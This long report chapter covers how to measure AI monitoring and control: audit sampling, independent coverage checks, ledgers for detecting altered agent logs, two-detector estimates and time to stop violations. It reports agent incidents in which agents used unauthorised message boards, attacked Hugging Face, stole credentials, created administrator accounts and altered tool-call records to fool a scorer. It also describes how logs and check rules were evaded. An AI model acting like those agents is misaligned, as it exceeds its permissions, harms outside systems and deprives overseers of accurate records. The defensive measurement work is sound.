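Even if an audit finds nothing, the monitor may have missed many violations. By the rule of three, finding none in 50,000 runs gives an upper limit of 3 in 50,000, or 60 in the full million. The developer could then say with 95% confidence only that the monitor's recall was at least 40%.

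### Reviewers who miss violations

The estimate of 60 missed violations assumes that the reviewers notice every violation in the runs they read. If they notice only 60%, the three they found suggest that the sample contained five and that the monitor missed about 100 in total. The monitor's estimated recall then falls from 40% to 29%, and the range becomes 12% to 67%.

Reviewers can dismiss real problems even when a monitor has flagged them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging training environments that let a model cheat or were otherwise faulty, and people reviewed each flag. The company found that in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Auditors reading unflagged runs don't even have a flag to draw their attention to a possible problem.

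The violations in an audit are also harder to detect than average, because the monitor has already missed them. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted violations may catch far fewer of these. The problem is worst when the reviewer is a language model similar to the monitor. If the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident had turned up in a random sample, a second model reading the same reasoning might have accepted it too. A reviewer that shares all of the monitor's blind spots will report no violations even when the monitor has missed some.

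Having two people read the sample separately gives a rough check on how many violations readers miss. Suppose the first reader finds three violations and the second finds four, including two of the first reader's three. This suggests that the second reader catches perhaps two thirds of all violations, so there would be about six in the sample and 120 in the full million. If some violations are hard for both readers to see, this estimate is too low.

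False finds are easier to correct than missed violations. A reviewer who wrongly marks one in 10,000 permitted runs as a violation will produce about five false finds in a sample of 50,000, which is more than the number of real ones. Each find adds 20 to the estimate, so someone has to confirm each one before scaling up the count, but that takes little work when there are only eight.

### Why rare violations need large samples

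In the example, the 1,000,000 unflagged runs include 60 missed violations, or about one in 17,000. The table shows how many of those runs reviewers would have to read to find at least one violation.

| Share audited | Runs read | Expected finds | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 12 | Under 0.001% |

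An audit of a thousand transcripts would almost certainly find no violations. Precision also improves slowly with larger audits, because the margin of error relative to the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of violations found. If reviewers read 200,000 runs and found 12 violations, they could narrow the estimate to roughly 35 to 100 missed violations, or a recall between about 29% and 53%.

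Even the 5% audit would take one person over four years of full-time work, because reading 50,000 runs at ten minutes each takes more than 8,000 hours. Language models will therefore do most of the reading, which makes it more important to know what they miss.

Anthropic's July figures show the same difficulty in a real case. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If it had randomly sampled 1% of the 141,006 runs it later searched, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six that contained an attack. The chance would have been 26% with a 5% sample and 50% with a sample of about 11%.

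Developers can improve these odds by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. The ExploitGym evaluation gives an idea of how much this could help. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work.

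Suppose the 60 missed violations are concentrated to the same degree, with 56 in the 220,000 runs on the hardest tasks and 4 in the other 780,000. Reviewers can still read only 50,000 runs, but they now take 35,000 from the first group and 15,000 from the second. They should expect to find about nine violations instead of three. Each violation found in the first group counts as about six missed violations, and each one found in the second counts as 52. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, and its standard error falls from about 34 violations to about 22.

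The developer still needs to audit 15,000 runs from the second group. A developer who audited only the hard tasks would be guessing where violations occur, much as Anthropic's first-stage scan did, and would have no estimate for the remaining 780,000 runs. The same objection applies to auditing only the runs that scored just below the monitor's threshold for flagging. If the monitor cannot detect a type of violation, runs containing it will score as low as any others.

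Auditors can also look for the conditions that make a violation possible, since these are usually more common than violations. For example, if a supposedly sealed test environment has an open internet connection, every run in that environment has it, even when the model never tries to use it. Reading a few runs from each environment could therefore reveal a fault that a random sample of attacks would probably miss.

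## Metrics computed independently of the system being checked

An auditor can sample only the runs on the developer's list, so a larger sample will not find runs that were never listed. The figures that a monitoring control produces about itself have the same weakness.

A monitor's dashboard typically calculates coverage by dividing the activity the monitor examined by the activity it received. If a research team sends its model calls by a route that isn't connected to the monitor, the dashboard omits those calls from both numbers, so coverage still looks close to 100%. A monitor that received only a tenth of a company's traffic would show 100% coverage if it examined everything it received.

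### Taking the total from another source

The developer can correct this by taking the total from a system that handles the activity whether or not the monitor receives it. Billing records are a good candidate because model calls use expensive computing time, which companies usually charge to a team. Request logs from the servers that run the model are another. The table compares the two counts for one day, using invented numbers.

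| Source of calls | Billed | Received by the monitor | Examined | Coverage on the dashboard | Share of billed calls examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 80,000 | 80,000 | 79,900 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Research jobs | 30,000 | 20,000 | 19,900 | 99.5% | 66.3% |
| Subagents | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | No row | 0% |
| Total | 125,000 | 100,000 | 99,800 | 99.8% | 79.8% |

The dashboard shows 99.8%, but the monitor examined just under 80% of the calls. Of the 25,200 calls it did not examine, it skipped only 200 that had reached it. A better monitor would therefore hardly help this developer, who needs to connect the missing sources. The subagents are the easiest to overlook because the dashboard has no row for them. (METR found a gap of this kind at Anthropic in early 2026.)

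Two totals can also agree by accident. If the monitor counts 5,000 retried calls twice and another 5,000 calls never reach it, the totals match. Staff should therefore match individual calls by their identifiers and list the unmatched ones from both the monitor's log and the billing records. A call that appears only in the monitor's log means that the billing total is incomplete.

Some mismatches are harmless. A call made just before midnight may be logged under different dates in the two systems, and a failed request may cost nothing. Before looking at the results, staff should write down which mismatches they will excuse, since almost any gap is easy to explain away afterwards.

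Billing records also have gaps. They omit models that a team runs on its own machines, and they count model calls rather than actions, so a script that an agent leaves running for hours adds nothing to the bill. If billing and monitoring both take their data from the same gateway, both miss traffic that bypasses it. A cruder count closer to the hardware, such as the hours of chip time the model servers used, is harder to bypass. If logged requests account for only 80% of those hours, something unlogged used the other 20%.

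Published coverage figures need a similar check of what the total includes. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through OpenAI's Responses API (an interface that programs use to call its models) from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The figure for internal Codex traffic was 99.2%. The 75% to 94% range covers only the Responses API route, and the monitor did not necessarily examine all eligible traffic. The range also describes the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026).

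### Independent data, code, people and incentives

A metric's data, its code, the people who compute it and their incentives can each be independent of the controls being checked. Each kind of independence protects against a different failure.

Independent data, which come from a source the controls do not write to, can reveal activity missing from the controls' own record. For example, a separate count of requests from Anthropic's contractors would have exposed the period when the biology classifiers and their log were both off for that traffic.

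Independent code guards against errors in the calculation. A program that silently drops unfinished runs gives the same wrong coverage figure every time it runs. If someone else writes a second program from the definition of coverage, without copying the first, the results will probably differ and somebody will look for the reason.

Independent people guard against shared assumptions, but hiring outsiders does not guarantee independence. Irregular, a separate firm, shared Anthropic's mistaken belief that the cybersecurity evaluations had no internet access.

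Independent incentives guard against a preference for good results, which can affect which runs people exclude, when they stop looking and what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence mainly in terms of incentives, saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who meets that standard but runs the company's script on the company's log will still miss everything the log omits. A company's finance department, by contrast, has separate data, code and staff but the same employer as the team being checked.

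Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic produced these figures itself and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. How much this monitoring adds will depend on whether the evaluators can get the totals from another source or only receive the finished numbers.

An AI agent with enough access could change the record of its own actions, which gives developers another reason to want independent data. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat observability tools, which record and display what their systems do, as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

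### Comparing agents' logs with an outside record

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not present during a run can check such a log. They first examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it.

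A hash chain does not solve this, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them. The researchers added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its integrity check in all 28.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some replies, such as those that contain several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Each log looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had a second record. They found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

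To measure how well readers detect false logs, researchers copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. They refined the changes until a strong language model that saw both versions could not tell the altered copy from the original. They then gave readers the original and the altered copy in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
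|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini has the highest recall in the table, but it also labelled two in five untouched logs as altered. The language models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated by something other than the agent's own words. The share they labelled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check of the quotations supported.

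The alternative was to have a separate program keep a ledger, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Two mechanical checks then compare the ledger with the harness's log. One looks for ledger entries missing from the log, which are omissions. The other looks for log entries with no counterpart in the ledger, which are additions or rewrites. In Shaw's experiment, the requesting software applied the same principle by keeping its own list of answers.

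Dai and colleagues tested the checks on one log at a time, as an auditor would have to use them. The last column of the next table covers only the check for additions and rewrites.

| Logs tested | Alterations reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
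| Later runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row shows why staff should decide in advance which mismatches to excuse. Most of the 37 false flags came from the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model and so does not appear in the ledger's record of messages. The researchers had already excused this mismatch for one log format. After reading the logs, they extended the exemption to two more formats and made other additions, which left one false flag. For the other two rows, they set every rule before the runs, and the check flagged none of the 140 clean logs.

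A check that never fires would also flag nothing, so the researchers ran a positive control. They compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all of them.

No false flags appeared in 140 logs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% on the false alarm rate. That limit is somewhat optimistic because the logs came from only five harnesses, each of which performed the same 14 tasks twice. The 37 earlier flags came mostly from one formatting quirk, so another unexpected quirk would probably affect many logs from one harness and none from the others. The effective sample size for estimating the false alarm rate on a sixth harness is therefore closer to five than to 140.

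The check for omissions did report 15 of the 84 clean GPT-5.5 logs. These were correct, since SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. (SWE-agent had dropped calls in 19 runs, so the check seems to have overlooked a few.)

Across the first two rows, the checks found 72 of 74 omissions, 44 of 45 rewrites and 57 of 62 additions. Of the five missed additions, two were in parts of the log that the rules do not cover, and three repeated text already in the ledger. The missed rewrite changed a final tool output. When the researchers gave a language model the rules and asked it to defeat them, it found one gap and exploited it in all 35 attempts. They closed the gap with a one-line repair, and the model then failed in all 50 attempts. The repaired check was stricter, though, and flagged two of 21 clean logs from one harness. The original check had passed both.

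A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log, so that the ledger's record of messages between the two contains it as well. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results to passes. The ledger's separate record of processes included the test program's own exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An AI developer that runs its own models is also the provider, so it would need an outside party to keep copies of the calls.

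The ledger helped the mechanical checks much more than it helped language models, which barely improved at identifying the fault in a run when they received it together with the log. The study tests whether a log is complete and accurate, not whether anyone recognises a violation in it. If an agent copies a file from a forbidden folder and the harness records this faithfully, the log passes both checks. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, compared with 10 to 34 hours of active work in Anthropic's incidents.

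### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A developer with two detectors can estimate how many violations both missed, using the method applied earlier to two people reading the same audit sample. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose detector A finds 30 violations and detector B finds 20, with 12 in common. A therefore found 12 of B's 20, or 60%. If A is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not B caught it, A's recall on all violations is also about 60%, and its 30 finds imply a total of 30/0.6 = 50. In general,

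N ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50.

Together the detectors found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different violations. The estimated total is about 50, which leaves about 12 that neither detector found. (This matches the number that both found only by coincidence.) One standard method gives a 95% interval for the total of roughly 42 to 69, so neither detector found roughly 4 to 31 of the violations.

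Both detectors must have had access to the same runs, and someone must confirm their finds before calculating the estimate. If five of A's 30 finds turn out to be false alarms that B did not share, the estimate drops from 50 to about 42.

The assumption that the detectors' successes are unrelated is harder to satisfy, because some violations are easier for both detectors to find and others may be invisible to both. The next table shows how 80 violations could produce the same counts.

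| Type of violation | Number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Subtle | 40 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Missing from the data both detectors use | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The formula still gives 50, but 42 violations escaped both detectors instead of 12. Nine of the 12 violations that both detectors found are conspicuous ones, which both are good at catching, so A appears to catch 60% of all violations when it catches only 37.5%. Neither detector finds any of the 20 violations in the third row, so those violations cannot affect the estimate.

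The estimate can also be too high if the detectors specialise in different violations. A network monitor and a monitor that reads agents' reasoning may share few finds only because each catches what the other is bad at catching. With three shared finds instead of 12, the formula would give 200. Two language models that read the same transcripts are much more likely to produce an estimate that is too low.

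Planted violations can partly check whether two detectors, A and B, miss the same things. If A catches 60% of the plants, B catches 40%, and their successes are unrelated, about 24% should be caught by both. An overlap of 35% would mean that they tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. This check cannot expose a shared blind spot for a type of violation that nobody thought to plant, so detectors that use separate data are more valuable than detectors that read the same log. Hugging Face, working from its own systems' records, noticed the July breach before OpenAI did.

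### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine that incident in August. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

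The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say the later visits led them to expand and revise their findings substantially.

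The investigators also reconciled coverage in practice. OpenAI had given them both the transcripts and a copy of the message board, so they randomly selected 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but because the transcripts had gaps, they held only a little over 90% of the activity. The check was limited because both datasets came from OpenAI and some agents had communicated elsewhere, though the investigators' scans suggested that these other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

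The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about what happened that week, but it provides very little evidence about how many other violations OpenAI's controls had missed.

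Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a two-million-token transcript. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice for reviewing the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on it. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also say they could not have done the inquiry in the time available without AI help. Adding a second model from another company might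 have reduced the problem, at least where the two models disagreed.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had altered part of the record of their tool calls in about 7% of them. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that the alterations were meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none, but those would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay*, kept where the agents could not reach it, would have let the investigators check the transcripts against it.

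### Objections to the terms

Some critics argued that this inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report and decides whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. They also objected to the short visits, the narrow list of questions and the use of a model involved in the incident. The investigators had no access to the internal research model that about 95% of the agents were running, so they could not rerun it to test their explanations. One suggestion was to give a neutral body the sort of access and editorial control that aviation accident investigators have.

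OpenAI said it needed to protect confidential information. It agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could disclose the general scope and terms of their work. It said that the transcripts were unredacted, and that its own researchers could not use the research model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they point out in the text, one of which concerned how the model had been trained. They took no payment for the assessment and consider early access of this kind a good precedent.

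The four kinds of independence help show where the disagreement lies. The investigators were separate people with their own methods, but OpenAI supplied the data and the model used to read it, and they depend on OpenAI for future access. Their work is a reasonable check on OpenAI's interpretation of the incident, but a weaker one on whether its records were complete.

OpenAI published its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Agreement between the two accounts adds less than agreement between independent ones would, because they drew on much of the same evidence and OpenAI used the outsiders' work to prepare its report. In the two-detector estimate, their overlap would be high even if both had missed a good deal.

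### Anthropic's wider agreements with METR

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four cybersecurity incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which allows it to look for violations that Anthropic did not already know about. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

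A broader arrangement followed on 15 October, under which Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

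As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the four incidents, though the list omits some of METR's work. METR had already published other assessments of Anthropic, which differed sharply in their redactions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, under terms that predated the October arrangement.

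METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not how well its controls work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. That right is broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier, so the two documents may fall under different terms.

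Wider access can therefore make a report harder for readers to check. METR did tell readers that important evidence was missing and described what it could of the redacted material, so they know roughly which conclusions they have to take on trust. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A coverage reconciliation is one of the easier tests to repeat. If Anthropic or OpenAI let an evaluator run one every month against billing or server records, the evaluator could publish the resulting percentage without disclosing the underlying activity.

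## Time to freeze: measuring how quickly a violation is stopped

Recall treats a violation that a monitor flags after two minutes and one that it flags after two weeks as equal successes. Time to freeze distinguishes them. It runs from the start of a violation until the activity has verifiably stopped, and it is the sum of five intervals:

T = (violation to log) + (log to alert) + (alert to decision) + (decision to stop order) + (order to verified stop).

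"Time to freeze" is not a standard term. Security teams measure time to detect, which usually runs from the start of a breach until someone recognises it, and time to contain, which runs until the intruder can do no more damage. Some teams count time to contain from the start of the breach and others from its detection, so a published figure means little without its definition.

The table breaks down an invented case in which an agent starts contacting a forbidden server at 14:00 and the activity stops 40 minutes later.

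| Interval | Ends at | Minutes | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation to log | 14:02 | 2 | Logs that arrive in batches |
| Log to alert | 14:10 | 8 | A monitor that runs on a schedule |
| Alert to decision | 14:31 | 21 | Other alerts in the queue, or doubt about this one |
| Decision to stop order | 14:33 | 2 | Uncertainty about who may stop the job |
| Order to verified stop | 14:40 | 7 | Programs that the agent started and that keep running |

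Even an instant alert would save this developer only eight minutes, because responders spend more than half of the total time deciding what to do. Elsewhere, the monitor may be the main source of delay. Wu's observer ran once a day, so almost 24 hours could pass between an error and the next run.

The last interval is easy to underestimate. OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds, but a program the agent has already launched may keep running without it. Staff have to check the machines as well as the model to verify that the job has stopped.

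### Timing a drill

Copying a forbidden file may take only a second, so there is nothing left to freeze by the time anyone reacts. A timing drill therefore needs a planted violation that continues until someone stops it. For example, a script can contact a forbidden server every ten seconds and send the next number in a sequence. The developer owns the server, which records when each number arrives. The first arrival time shows when the violation started, and the last shows when it stopped, to within ten seconds.

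The activity log and the alert system supply the next two timestamps, and the stop command supplies a fourth. The decision may not be recorded automatically, so responders have to note when they made it. The machines also need synchronised clocks, or some intervals could come out negative.

Staff should leave the server listening for at least a day after the stop, because an automatic scheduler may restart the job. A stop can also fail after a longer delay. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July 2026, but agents were on the internet again three days later.

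Timing drills, like other planted tests, should be unannounced. Staff should also choose the times at random from the whole week, because drills held only on weekday mornings make the response look faster than it is at other times. OpenAI's alert of 19 July, for example, came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, about five in the morning in San Francisco. If staff run enough drills, they should report night and weekend results separately.

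### Why an average misleads

Suppose staff plant ten continuing violations. Responders freeze eight of them after 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 22 and 40 minutes and never find the other two. The mean of the eight times is about 14 minutes, even though three of the ten violations ran past a 30-minute limit (the one that took 40 minutes and the two that responders never found).

The mean can also get worse when the monitoring improves. If a better monitor leads responders to the two missed violations after three hours each, the mean rises from 14 minutes to 48. A manager who judged the team by its mean would conclude that the new monitor had slowed it down. If the monitor had got worse and missed the 40-minute case too, the mean would have dropped to 11 minutes.

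A developer can avoid this by reporting the share of all planted violations that responders froze within a deadline.

| Deadline | Share of all ten frozen | Share of the eight that responders found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 100% |

The two undetected cases should stay in the data as what statisticians call censored observations, because staff know that each violation lasted at least as long as the drill but not how long it would have lasted. Dropping them would make the response look faster than it is. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study the same way, since leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

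If staff follow every plant for a full 24 hours, they need only the proportions in the middle column. If they end some drills early, they can use survival curves, as medical researchers do. These curves assume that the drills ended early would otherwise have gone like the rest, which is wrong if staff tend to cut short the drills that are going badly.

The median is less sensitive than the mean. It is 13.5 minutes when the two unfinished cases are counted as longer than all the others, but it would still be 13.5 minutes if the four slowest cases had each run for a week.

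Ten plants are too few for a firm conclusion. If responders freeze seven of ten within 30 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 35% to 93%. To show that responders freeze at least 90% of violations in time, a developer needs 29 plants, all frozen in time. This is the same number needed to show a recall of 90%, because a late freeze counts as a miss.

The share frozen can never exceed the share detected, so the developer should report the share frozen separately for each type of violation, as with recall. In the example, the two violations that nobody found might both be of one type, and the developer would then learn nothing about that type from the quick times for the other eight.

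### OpenAI's targets

In its August technical report, OpenAI set targets for parts of this process. Once its chain-of-thought monitors flag concerning activity, a system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. Paged teams then have another 30 minutes to clear the flag before they are expected to pause the activity. The two steps total about an hour, and the stop order adds less than a minute.

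At the pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, that hour would allow about 160 actions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of them failed and led nowhere. The average also doesn't show bursts of activity, and a few successful actions can do most of the damage. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's production systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Pausing them within the first hour would probably have prevented most of that escalation.

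The hour starts when a monitor flags the activity, so the targets don't limit how long a violation can run before then. Only drills and real alerts can show how often staff meet the targets.

People may also fail to answer a page. In August, OpenAI was working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responded within a short time. This would limit the time between alert and decision, which otherwise lasts until someone responds. The company was also developing tools to simultaneously halt every evaluation of a given type, or every job using a given type of agent.

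### OpenAI's response from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI's log of the Hugging Face incident is detailed enough to time parts of a real response.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud |
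| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active evaluation runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work with the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the family |

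Responders made the first stops five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and much of the serious damage inside OpenAI happened in that time. The 956 stolen secrets included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring sensors, so the delay could have put the monitoring tool itself at risk. If staff had paused the activity within an hour of the alert, the pause would have come 100 minutes before the logged time of the theft.

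The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but the log shows the first stops on 19 July. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have given a day's warning. At the pace shown in the log, that would probably have been enough time to stop the active runs.

Stopping the runs did not remove the access that agents had gained, and the administrator account remained for another seven hours. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model had already used material left from earlier runs to regain administrator access. Verifying a stop therefore requires checking that the agents' credentials and accounts no longer work, as well as that every agent has stopped.

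On 29 July, a checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) was still running, with little traffic, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI's account does not connect it with any further attack. But someone had confirmed a shutdown using an incomplete list, and the step on 25 July suggests that other uses of the model had also continued or remained possible.

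As with coverage, the remedy is to compare the list with an independent source, such as the request logs of the servers that run the models. Staff can also test the shutdown procedure by running a harmless, rarely used copy of a model under another team's account and checking whether a shutdown drill finds it.

How long did OpenAI take to freeze the violation? The answer depends on which events count as its start and its end.

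| Start | First runs stopped, 19 July | Family reported shut down, 23 July | Last known checkpoint stopped, 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 19 July | 5.6 hours | 4 days | 10 days |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July | Nearly 12 days | 15 days | 21 days |
| First forbidden internet access, 26 May | 54 days | 58 days | 64 days |

The fairest single figure is probably the 12 days from 8 July to 19 July, with a note that OpenAI needed ten more days to find the last checkpoint. Starting the count on 26 May would merge several separate violations into one. Quoting 5.6 hours would make a company look fast, but that figure leaves out everything before the alert.

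Even 8 July is only the earliest known date for that round of internet access. When logs have gaps, investigators may date a violation from its first surviving trace and so underestimate the time to freeze. A drill avoids this problem because staff choose when the violation starts.

### Responses measured in seconds

Software can respond much faster than people. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests a system that checks for an incident after each step an agent takes. Each of the system's rules names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and lists what to do about it. After the agent uses that tool, the system has it check whether the incident has occurred. If so, the agent carries out the listed steps, such as deleting a sensitive file that it copied to an unprotected folder, and ends its task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

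The researchers tried this with three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5. The table gives the times in seconds and the number of incidents the system detected.

| Agent | Check | Response | Writing the new rule | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 | 542 of 567 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 | 143 of 143 |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 44 of 47 |

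The check and the response together took between 17 and 38 seconds. This is shorter than the full time to freeze because timing starts when a rule is triggered, after the step that caused the incident has finished. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with time to contain, which covers whole breaches and often lasts days or months.

The times also cover only the incidents that the system detected. The other 28 have no detection time, so they do not affect the results, however long they would have lasted. Nineteen of them came from two categories of faulty code, though the researchers attribute low counts like these to agents that often failed to produce the intended fault. People who knew the risk categories in the test also wrote the rules. When a language model wrote them instead, from general descriptions and a few examples, detection for the coding agent fell to 85%.

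For many incidents, even seven seconds was too long. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding task, the researchers did not score the clean-up because nobody could undo the incident. For example, the system detected all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but only after the files were public.

AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own last action and repair the damage. That may work well for accidents, but an agent trying to hide a violation could not be trusted to do either. A developer concerned about concealment would therefore need a separate program to check each action and stop the agent.

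### How fast is fast enough

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight must keep up with the system it oversees. It counts control as lost once people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A working kill command therefore still fails if it comes after the harm. The paper attributes such delays mainly to organisations that take too long to decide after the responsible people see the need to act, and to warnings that reach those people late.

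The paper contrasts a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act. The time to freeze has to be shorter than the time until serious harm, which varies enormously between violations. Most actions do no harm, so overseers don't need to keep up with every one. A literal requirement that they act faster than the agent would rule out human review, since even 160 actions an hour leaves only 22 seconds for each.

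Agents regained internet access on 8 July and first compromised Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so a response that took several hours could have prevented the breach. Posting a secret file online takes only a moment, which is too fast for an alert to reach a person in time, so a developer has to block such actions beforehand or require approval for them. Deadlines should therefore depend on how quickly each type of violation can cause harm. If a team bases its deadline on its current response time, it will meet the deadline even when that response is too slow to prevent harm.

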